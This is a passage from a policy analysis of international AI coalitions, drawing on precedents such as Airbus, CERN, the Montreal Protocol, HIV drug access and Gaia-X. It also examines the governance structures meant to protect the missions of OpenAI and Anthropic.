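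A coalition that bargains faces a similar problem. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines to win access for all of Europe, the Dutch company ASML would lose the sales while every member shared the benefit. Unless the other members compensated the Netherlands, it would have good reason to make a separate deal.

### How to keep a coalition together

Leicht's remedy is for members to irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and computing. If each country in the example has already paid $60 billion that it cannot get back, it has only $40 billion left to pay. Staying is then worth $120 billion, so the American offer of $80 billion is no longer enough.

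This works only while members believe in the project. If its chance of success falls to 50%, staying is worth $40 billion on average and the American offer is again worth more. In this example, members stay only if they think success is at least 75% likely, which is a lot to expect of a new laboratory trying to catch up with the world's best. The commitment also has no effect before countries sign, when joining is worth $60 billion and the American deal $80 billion, so the United States would do best to make its offers early. Asking for irrevocable payments may even make governments more reluctant to join.

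Physical assets are harder to commit than money. A member that hosts the project's data centre could leave and refuse to let the others use it. Leicht would spread the computing and offices among several countries, which limits the damage from any one departure. A project could also plan to survive with fewer members. If the laboratory in the example needed only $300 billion, the United States would have to buy off three countries instead of two.

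Brookings proposes making access to shared computing, models and contracts depend on continued contributions, while leaving members free to work with American or Chinese companies. A country could then accept the $80 billion package and keep its $60 billion gain from the project. The United States could break up the coalition only by insisting that its partners choose between the package and the project, as it seems to do in the draft letter. Long-term purchasing contracts would also help, because companies that sell to other members' hospitals and railways would lobby their own government to stay.

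Even with these remedies, a coalition needs a project that its members value more than what they could get separately. This favours starting with something modest, such as four countries buying a rail safety system together. They have less to gain than the owners of a frontier model, but the United States has much less reason to break them up.

### Less commercial capture, or one more competitor?

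A coalition can make its members less dependent on American suppliers without changing what AI companies build. This is clearest in bargaining, which, if it succeeds, lets a French hospital use the same model as an American one on the same terms, while Anthropic or OpenAI still decides what that model is for. France may become more dependent as its hospitals and ministries adapt to the product.

Leicht's project would probably change a little more. It would not need consumer revenue at first, so it could avoid addictive products and other uses that make AI unpopular. But it would copy the structure of American AI companies, recruit from them and pursue the same kind of model. Once it had a product, it would need income, and Leicht suggests that governments might have to steer their own industries towards the product even where there were American alternatives. He would also later sell part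 of the company to private investors.

Public ownership could create a new form of regulatory capture. Governments that had invested $500 billion would lose money if their regulators delayed a release, and the officials responsible for the project would have been chosen because they believed in it. The company would not need to lobby for favourable rules as a private company does, because the governments setting the rules would be its shareholders. An independent regulator with the power to block releases would reduce the danger, but the coalition would have to create it before spending the money.

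The Public AI Company is harder to judge. Tan and colleagues want it to put public value first but also want its managers to base commercial decisions on what customers need. These aims are compatible for a translation service that many people will pay for, but they conflict for a tool like the millet disease detector, whose users have no money. The company would build such a tool only if a member government paid for it or the company's rules required it.

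Brookings' plan comes closest to steering AI, because governments would order tools for particular public services. But its main aim is national independence, and a reliable power grid controller might have found a buyer without the plan. A coalition could go further by reserving part of its purchases for work that companies neglect, such as shared medical data or tools for preventing disease. Otherwise, its members may just replace an American supplier with a European or Japanese one that behaves in much the same way.

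### A joint laboratory or a treaty

A treaty limiting dangerous AI and a joint laboratory would have different aims, but they would compete for the same diplomats and leverage. Leicht concedes that protecting his project would use up some of the coalition's best bargaining assets. Governments could instead offer reliable supplies of chipmaking machines in return for inspections of large data centres or shared limits on the most dangerous training runs. If they had already used that leverage to get chips for their own laboratory, they would have little left to offer.

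A new competitor could also make a treaty harder to negotiate. The United States and China would have to agree with a third party that had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up. That party would have a strong incentive to resist limits until its own model was ready. Calling the laboratory a "CERN" may obscure this difficulty, since CERN's physicists are not racing to deploy a product with military uses.

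The main reply is that no such treaty is in sight. Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that the politics and economics of AI make global coordination "close to impossible" at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek global guardrails, but accepted that these would need the support of both countries. A middle power that waits for them could end up without a treaty or any capacity of its own.

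Whether the joint laboratory conflicts with a treaty depends on what the laboratory does. Racing to build a frontier model would conflict directly with a treaty, while developing ways to inspect data centres and test models would provide some of the tools a future treaty would need. The second kind of laboratory costs much less and gives the United States less reason to oppose it. It would not protect its members from being cut off again, but neither would a treaty on dangerous AI unless the treaty also guaranteed access.

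## What coalitions achieved in other technologies

European governments built Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN together, and a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, led almost every country to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A looser alliance of patients, drug makers and governments made HIV treatment affordable in poor countries. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt to depend less on American cloud companies, is the closest precedent for a coalition in AI and the least successful of the five.

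### Airbus

In the 1960s American companies dominated the market for airliners, and no European manufacturer sold enough of one model to bring its costs down. In 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to pay the whole cost of developing a wide-body jet, the A300. The British government then left because it doubted the aircraft would sell, though the British company Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings. France and West Germany formed Airbus Industrie in 1970, and Spain and the Netherlands soon joined, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain came back in 1979.

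Each country made different parts of the A300. France supplied the cockpit and control systems, Germany and France the fuselage, Britain the wings, the Netherlands the wings' moving parts and Spain the horizontal tail, according to American Compass (2023). Workers in Toulouse assembled the aircraft. A government that left the project risked losing factories and jobs at home, and the others could not easily replace the parts its country made.

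The governments funded Airbus through "launch aid", which meant loans on better terms than a bank would offer. Airbus repaid them through a royalty on each aircraft it sold. If the governments lent €1 billion and collected €4 million per aircraft, for example, they would get their money back, without interest, after 250 sales. If Airbus sold only 100, they would recover €400 million and lose the rest, whereas a bank would still demand full repayment. Taxpayers therefore carried a risk that could have ruined a private company.

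Airbus's A300 entered service with Air France in 1974, but from late 1975 to early 1977 hardly any airline ordered one. Airbus then lent four aircraft to Eastern, an American airline, for six months, and in 1978 Eastern ordered 23. Airbus did not make an operating profit until 1990. *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry* (Klepper, 1994) reports that European governments had spent at least $11–12 billion on Airbus by the early 1990s, and that some American estimates were as high as $20 billion.

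### Who gained from Airbus

*European Industrial Policy* (Neven and Seabright, 1995) simulated the aircraft industry to estimate what Airbus was worth. It found that the governments would probably earn a comfortable return, mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits. Passengers and airlines would gain only a little, because although more competition lowers prices, each manufacturer then builds fewer aircraft and saves less from large-scale production. Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997.

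Airlines benefited from the subsidies through lower aircraft prices. In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) studied a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe to limit government support for aircraft. Airbus and Boeing prices rose by about 3.7% afterwards. The estimate compares prices before and after a single agreement, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the rise.

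In *National and European Champions*, an essay from ten years after the simulation, Seabright concludes that such subsidies may make sense for Europe but are self-defeating for the world. They also provoked retaliation. In 2019, after the World Trade Organization had ruled against the loans, the United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods. A year later, Europe put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods over support for Boeing.

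The A380, a double-decker that Airbus designed to compete with Boeing's 747, shows what can go wrong even at a successful coalition. Irwin and Pavcnik estimated that in the late 1990s, a 1% rise in one aircraft model's price increased the market share of others in the same range class by 1.4%, but that of models outside it by only 0.05%. A new long-range aircraft would therefore take customers mainly from other long-range aircraft, including two that Airbus already made. Before the launch, they predicted that the A380 could cut the 747's share of the long-range market by up to 14.8 percentage points and would hurt Airbus's own models even more.

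Airlines came to prefer smaller twin-engined jets, and Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251. Repayment depended on sales, so the governments could not collect royalties on the aircraft that Airbus never sold.

Seabright thinks few industries suit the Airbus model. Aircraft have very high fixed costs and become much cheaper to make in large numbers. Airlines' requirements are also unusually easy to state: a plane must carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and on little fuel. In such an industry, long-term funding matters more than flexibility, and a government's reluctance to close a failing project can even help.

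Frontier models, like airliners, have high fixed costs, but they become outdated sooner. Airbus survived a slow start because it could keep selling the A300, of which it sold 481 between 1974 and 1998. If an AI coalition found no customers for its model for two years, it would have to train a new one.

Seabright found no rigorous evidence that politicians are worse than company executives at choosing projects, but politicians are much slower to end failures. He cites a study of British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992 in which half the growth in labour productivity came from productive plants replacing unproductive ones. This is a serious objection to a coalition that gives each member a factory or laboratory, since no member will want to close its own.

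### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN under a treaty that took effect in 1954. None of them alone could afford an accelerator to match the American ones, and their physicists were leaving for the United States. The United States helped the project. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, that Europe create a joint laboratory. An AI coalition seeking to escape dependence on American companies could expect much less goodwill from the United States.

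CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth, but each has one vote on the governing council. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. It limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", a phrase Wright quotes in a project for an AI governance course. He warns there that the analogy with CERN can give a false sense that we know how to build such an institution for AI.

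CERN's members stay mainly because their physicists need its accelerators, which no single member could replace. CERN also uses its old accelerators to feed particles into newer ones, so a country that leaves gives up equipment it has already helped to pay for. Even so, in 1968 Britain refused to help build the next large accelerator, and the other members argued over which country should host it. In 1970 CERN's planners proposed building it beside the existing laboratory, which was cheaper and avoided the choice of a new host country. Britain then joined the project.

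CERN's physicists discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist there, invented the World Wide Web in 1989, and in 1993 CERN made the software free for anyone to use. That same year, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been more powerful than anything at CERN, after spending about $2 billion on it. No single parliament could have cancelled CERN, because it was established by treaty. But the American project's estimated cost had more than doubled, so the comparison is weak evidence that a treaty protects research.

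CERN's members can bargain much more easily because CERN has no product to sell. They contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, so one percentage point of the cost is about 12 million francs. If a joint AI laboratory became worth as much as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, one percent of it would be worth $17.5 billion. Members would have good reason to fight over their shares and keep the results secret. Researchers could also leave and sell what they had learned, which physicists who helped find the Higgs boson cannot do.

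AI also lacks a single huge machine like the one that keeps physicists working together. In *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland reports that critics of a "CERN for AI" objected that AI computing need not be in one place. Another group of researchers, competing for the same European money, wanted a network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory instead.

### The Montreal Protocol

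Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, sprays and solvents. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs might destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most sprays by 1978, which was easy because a pump could do the same job. Other uses needed new chemicals. Some manufacturers began researching them but stopped around 1981, because the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and governments seemed unlikely to require them.

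In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened this to a complete ban. Both production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with them. Suppose replacing CFCs costs a country 100 but brings it only 20 in benefits, because the rest go to other countries. Acting alone would lose it 80. Now suppose it has ten equal trading partners, and staying out costs it 12 in lost trade for each partner that has joined. It would still stay out if six had joined, since it would lose only 72, but a seventh would bring the loss to 84 and make joining worthwhile. Once it joins, the cost of staying out rises for the countries that trade with it.

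In the joint AI laboratory from the earlier example, by contrast, each departure made the remaining members more likely to lose their money. The negotiators in Montreal also reduced the danger of a weak start by having the protocol take effect only when countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol, since they had little responsibility for the damage to the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its richer members added a fund to pay the cost of switching to other chemicals, with more money if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

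*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned the 14 most promising substitutes for CFCs, and found few before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987 and many afterwards. Chemists had known of most of these molecules for decades, but didn't know how toxic they were or how to produce and use them cheaply on an industrial scale. This is evidence against the common claim that the protocol succeeded because substitutes were already available.

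Interest in all chemicals might have been growing, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. By this comparison, the protocol increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which compared the substitutes with a mix of the other chemicals weighted to resemble them before 1987, gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are large.

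Patents rose gradually after the signing, and the increase became clear only in 1989, which suggests that companies had not been keeping earlier discoveries secret until the treaty. Patents also rose about as much for substitutes that manufacturers did not use in consumer appliances, which is evidence against the explanation that consumers became worried after scientists firmly linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole in March 1988. Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies for this research. Companies may still have expected national bans even without a treaty, though the US industry had blocked wider limits after 1980.

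This is probably the most encouraging of the five cases for steering AI development. Private companies did most of the research, and governments changed its direction without choosing a winner among the substitutes. Dugoua also concludes that a modest but binding first target made companies invent, and that their inventions made the next target cheaper to meet, which allowed governments to agree to a ban they could not have agreed to in 1987.

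Many of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to reduce them too.

An AI treaty could borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade rule more easily than its ban on CFCs, because harmful AI is much harder to identify than a CFC. Governments could agree to buy AI only from companies that meet a few checkable conditions, such as letting customers move their data to a competitor. A company might ignore these conditions if it earned 2% of its revenue from those governments, but not if it earned 40%.

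### HIV medicines

The campaign for HIV treatment, which had no treaty or headquarters, began with patients in the United States, where the first HIV drug, AZT, went on sale in 1987 for about $8,000 a year. Members of the protest group ACT UP blockaded the drug regulator's offices in 1988. They also taught themselves how clinical trials work, and argued that trials should not force patients to give up other medicines and that researchers should not have to wait for deaths to show that a drug worked.

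By the early 1990s AIDS activists sat on committees that planned government-funded trials. In 1992 the US regulator formally adopted a faster route to approval based on early signs of benefit, such as immune cell counts. This shortened the wait for a result, as blood counts had for leukaemia drugs, but early signs could mislead. In 1993 a large British and French trial found that taking AZT early raised patients' cell counts but did not help them live longer.

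From 1996, combinations of three drugs kept HIV patients alive, but almost nobody in Africa could afford them. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. It could do so because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, only on ways of making them.

| Year | Price of a year's treatment in poor countries | Patients that $10 million could treat for a year |
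| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | More than $10,000 at the usual price | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 2001 | $350 (Cipla's offer) | About 28,600 |
| 2023 | Less than $45 | More than 222,000 |

Cipla's offer explains only part of the fall in prices, since patent holders had begun offering poor countries discounts in 2000. The alliance worked because each group supplied something the others lacked. Patients, including those in South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign, made high prices politically damaging. In April 2001, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper imports. Generic manufacturers had the factories. That November, governments declared at the World Trade Organization that patent rules should not stop them from protecting public health, and from 2002 international funds paid for the drugs on a large scale.

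Most of this changed who could get existing drugs, which is redistribution rather than steering. But one result changed what companies made. Cipla combined three drugs into a single pill that was much easier to take and distribute. The patent holders had not made it because the three drugs belonged to three different companies.

The Medicines Patent Pool, which began in 2010, tries to get the same results by agreement. It asks patent holders for permission to license their drugs in low- and middle-income countries, then offers licences to generic manufacturers. More than 60% of these licences are royalty-free, and most of the others cost about 5% of sales. The pool also seeks permission for combined pills and children's versions. Patent holders give up little, because they earn little in the poorest countries and can exclude larger markets such as Brazil and China. They also improve their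 reputation, and the pool pays for the negotiations.

Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, followed 173 products in 129 countries. Once a drug entered the pool for a given country, the chance that at least one generic manufacturer had a licence there rose more than fivefold. To check whether the pool had simply obtained the most promising drugs, Galasso and Schankerman also compared its drugs with those it had wanted in 2010 but failed to get, and found similar results.

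Patients benefited less than one would expect from the licensing figures. In the countries with sales data, which exclude sub-Saharan Africa, the chance that a generic manufacturer launched a drug rose by only 40%. The pool licenses a drug for many countries at once, so a company that wants to sell in three also gets licences for dozens it will never enter. Patent holders also became less active in a country once the pool covered it.

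In a later version of the study, Galasso and Schankerman (2022) estimate the benefit at about $27 million between 2010 and 2018, compared with running costs of about $23 million between 2010 and 2015. They call the benefit an extreme lower bound, mainly because it leaves out many countries. The Conversation's *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered* reports its author's own analysis, which found no loss of incentives to innovate, although cheaper drugs could in principle have discouraged research.

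AI companies might accept a similar arrangement for customers who bring them almost no revenue. A company could license a medical model for free to clinics in the poorest countries while still charging hospitals elsewhere. That would widen access, but only once a company had made the model.

### Gaia-X

France tried to build its own alternative to American cloud companies before it looked for partners. In 2010 it set aside €150 million for a large data centre under a project called Andromède. The companies involved fell out, and the government gave two competing ventures €75 million each. According to *Europe's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (Autolitano and Pawlowska, 2021), neither offered enough to compete with Amazon or Microsoft.

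France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2019 to connect Europe's many small cloud providers into one network, so that customers could combine their services as easily as they could buy everything from Amazon. Founding members included Deutsche Telekom, Orange, SAP, Siemens and BMW. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and China's Alibaba also took part from the start, according to heise online's *The dead live longer*.

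The members of Gaia-X never agreed on what they were building. Francesco Bonfiglio, who ran the association, recalls in the AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed* that some wanted a European cloud giant, others wanted a lobby against American companies, and others wanted a body that would write compulsory standards. Bonfiglio says competition law required Gaia-X to admit everyone, and he still defends the decision. He thinks the mistake was letting lobbyists inside and outside the association weaken its requirements.

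Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market, so a strict rule on European ownership would have excluded most of the services that customers already used. A dominant supplier gains from joining Gaia-X if it can help write a standard that its own products pass. *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026) calls the inclusion of these companies paradoxical, but argues that Gaia-X still pursues European independence in a broad sense, by building compliance with its rules into the technology.

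Gaia-X missed its target of working prototypes by the summer of 2021, according to Forrester's *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud*. Seven years after its launch, it has more than 300 members but no data centre and no cloud service to sell, Soldavini reports in *Europe's big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*. It produces rules and certificates that let organisations check each other's identity and share data securely. All About Industries' *Gaia-X Lives* counts more than 180 applications that use them, including Catena-X, through which car makers and their suppliers exchange data.

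European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Much of the fall probably came before Gaia-X could have had any effect, so it doesn't prove that Gaia-X failed, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. The providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. Their share fell because the market grew sixfold and American companies, which now invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, took most of the growth.

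Gaia-X also lacked a large, committed customer. The national airlines of Airbus's member countries could give the A300 its first orders, but no government told its ministries to use Gaia-X services. The European Commission has since begun buying cloud services that meet its own tests of independence, under contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). That is an average of at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of the European cloud market in 2024.

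### Why some coalitions lasted

| Coalition | What members gained by staying | What outsiders lost | Deliverable | Buyers or users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus | Factories, jobs and loan repayments | A share of the work | One airliner at first | Airlines, after a slow start |
| CERN | Accelerators and a vote on their use | A vote, and secure access | Accelerators for physics | Physicists |
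| Montreal Protocol | Trade and, for poorer countries, money | Trade with members | An end to listed chemicals | Manufacturers that had to replace CFCs |
| HIV medicines | Cheap drugs, or a better reputation | Access to the lowest prices | A short list of drugs | Governments and donors |
| Gaia-X | Influence over the rules | Very little | Disputed | Few |

Each of the four successful coalitions had a narrow deliverable, people who needed it, and members who had something to lose by leaving. Penalties for outsiders mattered much more in some cases than in others. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, including those that don't help protect it, so the Montreal Protocol had to penalize countries that stayed out. Airbus needed no such penalty, because countries that stayed out got no aircraft factories. By the same reasoning, a treaty that limits dangerous AI would need a penalty for outsiders,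 while a joint laboratory would mainly need to be worth more to its members than it costs them.

Famous successes are over-represented among the coalitions described here, as they were among the public programmes. Nobody has counted how many successful and failed technology coalitions had a narrow deliverable. If eight of ten successful coalitions had one, but so did 32 of 40 failed ones, the proportion would be 80% in both groups, and having a narrow deliverable would not predict success.

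Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, failed commercially even though the project had a very narrow goal and firmly committed members. A new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and the government's lawyers feared that France would sue, so Britain stayed. Only the two countries' national airlines bought the aircraft for regular service, and they took 14 in all. Seabright blames the failure on engineers who paid too little attention to customers and on some bad luck with American regulators.

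Concorde shows a risk in Leicht's proposal that members of an AI project commit most of their money irreversibly, because such a commitment would also keep them in a project that should end. Members could instead commit their money in stages, releasing each stage only when customers have placed a set amount of orders. Andromède and Concorde both aimed to build something quite specific and found few customers. Two cases are very little evidence, but they suggest that finding buyers before building matters more than binding a coalition's members.

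## Changing AI companies from inside and outside

Public programmes and coalitions do little to change existing AI companies. Changing those companies directly would be cheaper. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to create legal structures that would stop profit from overriding the companies' missions. Staff have since put pressure on both companies, and in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government to limit the whole industry.

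### Legal devices that protect a mission

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Shareholders can therefore replace leaders who give up too much profit, regardless of the company's stated mission. Founders have four main ways to prevent this.

| Device | How it works | Who can enforce it | How it can be undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control by a nonprofit | A charity appoints the company's directors | The state's attorney general | With the attorney general's agreement |
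| Profit cap | Investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple, and the rest goes to the charity | The charity, with the attorney general behind it | By renegotiation |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects | Shareholders with a large enough stake | By the board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Trust that appoints directors | Trustees with no financial stake elect some of the board | Whoever the trust agreement names | However the trust agreement allows |

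Members of the public can't enforce any of these in court, although they are supposed to benefit.

Public benefit status is the weakest of the four. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that Delaware law does not tell directors how much weight to give profit, so a board could give it 20% or, presumably, 90%. Directors who are informed and have no personal interest in a decision win in court unless no sensible person would have approved it, and even if they lose, they usually owe no damages. The status mostly permits directors to sacrifice profit rather than requiring them to, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges in explaining why the company wanted something more.

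Shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 2% was about $35 billion. Listing therefore lowered the required holding to $2 million, which an advocacy group could afford, though it would probably lose the lawsuit.

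### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Donations could not pay for enough computing, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to take $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

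In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Concern about safety was apparently part of the reason. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but Microsoft, which owned 49% of the nonprofit's subsidiary, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors stepped down.

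One director had argued that destroying OpenAI "could be consistent with the board's mission". That may have been right, but destroying the company wouldn't have stopped its work, because the staff would have continued it at Microsoft. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on keeping it. Under the structure they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

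The company removed the profit cap, partly because the investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on its removal. The foundation gave up its claim on profits above the cap in exchange for 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company reaches a certain value. If the capped claims had added up to $1 trillion, the foundation would have received only the value above that. Ignoring the extra shares, it is now better off only if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. At $3 trillion, it would have $780 billion instead of $2 trillion.

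Removing OpenAI's cap on investors' profits probably affects who gets rich more than what the company builds. Investors with capped profits want to make as much money as any others until they reach the cap, so the cap was mainly a form of redistribution.

The foundation has strong formal powers over safety, but at the start all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so it was mostly supervising itself. The attorneys general could intervene, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the staff or political strength to do it well. The attorneys general can also agree to loosen the rules. Fried told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so because its structure was putting off investors (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

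### Anthropic's trust before and after the share sale

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The four in office in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz sees the trust as serving good governance rather than AI safety.

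Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's lawyers. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they say that the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust, but they mention nobody who would do so for the public. They also describe a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority.

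Critics disagree about whether the failsafe was a flaw. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter, who call the failsafe a "kill switch", think it made the trust workable, because trustees who can lose their positions will avoid reckless decisions. A trust that shareholders can abolish is less likely to wreck the company, but also less likely to stop it from doing something dangerous and profitable.

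The trust's majority was fragile even without the failsafe. When Anthropic prepared to list, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. Published accounts disagree about which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter include Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, while loops infers that shareholders elected her.

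The share sale in November 2026 rearranged the votes.

| Holder | What its shares decide |
| --- | --- |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Ordinary shareholders, including the public | The remaining 49.9% |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
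| Employees, through a special class | A few limited matters |

The founders had no extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Early investors used to elect one director themselves, but the founders' special share now decides that seat. The sale therefore moved power away from investors, who, on Bernstein's evidence, might have made the company's research less original. The founders keep the special share even if they give away nearly all their other stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share expires once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the vote of the ordinary shareholders.

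Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only if the employees do not side with them. Both groups also own stock. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, so a one-dollar rise in the share price makes each $240 million richer, or $48 million after giving away the 80% they promised.

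Suppliers have influence beyond any shares they own. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner does not claim that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

The founders say the structure will affect products. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in their letter to investors, they promise to keep advertising out of Claude because advertising revenue would create pressure to make people use it more. This is a real choice about what to build, though users can't enforce it. In the letter, the founders also reserve the right to move slowly for the sake of safety. Competition has already weakened one such commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a rival had released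 a comparable one.

Anthropic's legal purpose, "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", is more about how the company works than whom it serves. A board could follow it without the company ever building a tool for millet farmers. Founders who wanted such tools would have to write them into the purpose or give the trust a budget to pay for them.

### Ben & Jerry's and Danone

Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company that let self-appointed guardians of a mission override its investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about two decades. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever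 securities. Unilever then did the opposite of what the board wanted and gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians on the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed investors and damaged their own cause. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and Fried has worked as an expert witness in a dispute connected to one of them. A simpler explanation for why both boards lost is that they had the legal right to decide but didn't control what they needed to carry out their decisions. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations, and OpenAI's employees could leave.

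Danone, the French food company, relied on a legal status closer to that of a public benefit corporation. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, with social and environmental aims in its statutes. The chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits. Danone's shares lost about a quarter of their value that year. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership, and the board removed Faber in March 2021.

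Danone kept its mission status. French law requires an independent body to check such a company's progress on its mission, and a court can stop the company from advertising the status if it falls short, but neither the body nor the court can keep a chief executive in his job. Investors may not have objected to the mission, since Danone had done worse than Nestlé and Unilever, and the pandemic had hurt its sales of bottled water. But a chief executive most needs investors' patience when results are poor, and Danone's mission status did not help him then.

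### Does a company that lasts serve the public better?

Denmark has much more experience with owners that can't easily sell. Foundations control many of its largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder permanently gives shares to the foundation, and a public authority supervises it and must approve major changes to its statutes. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that these companies survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less.

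Foundation-owned companies may last longer partly because founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Suppose 10% of new companies last 40 years, but 50% of established ones last another 40. Foundation-owned companies would then be five times as likely as new companies to last 40 years, even if foundation ownership had no effect.

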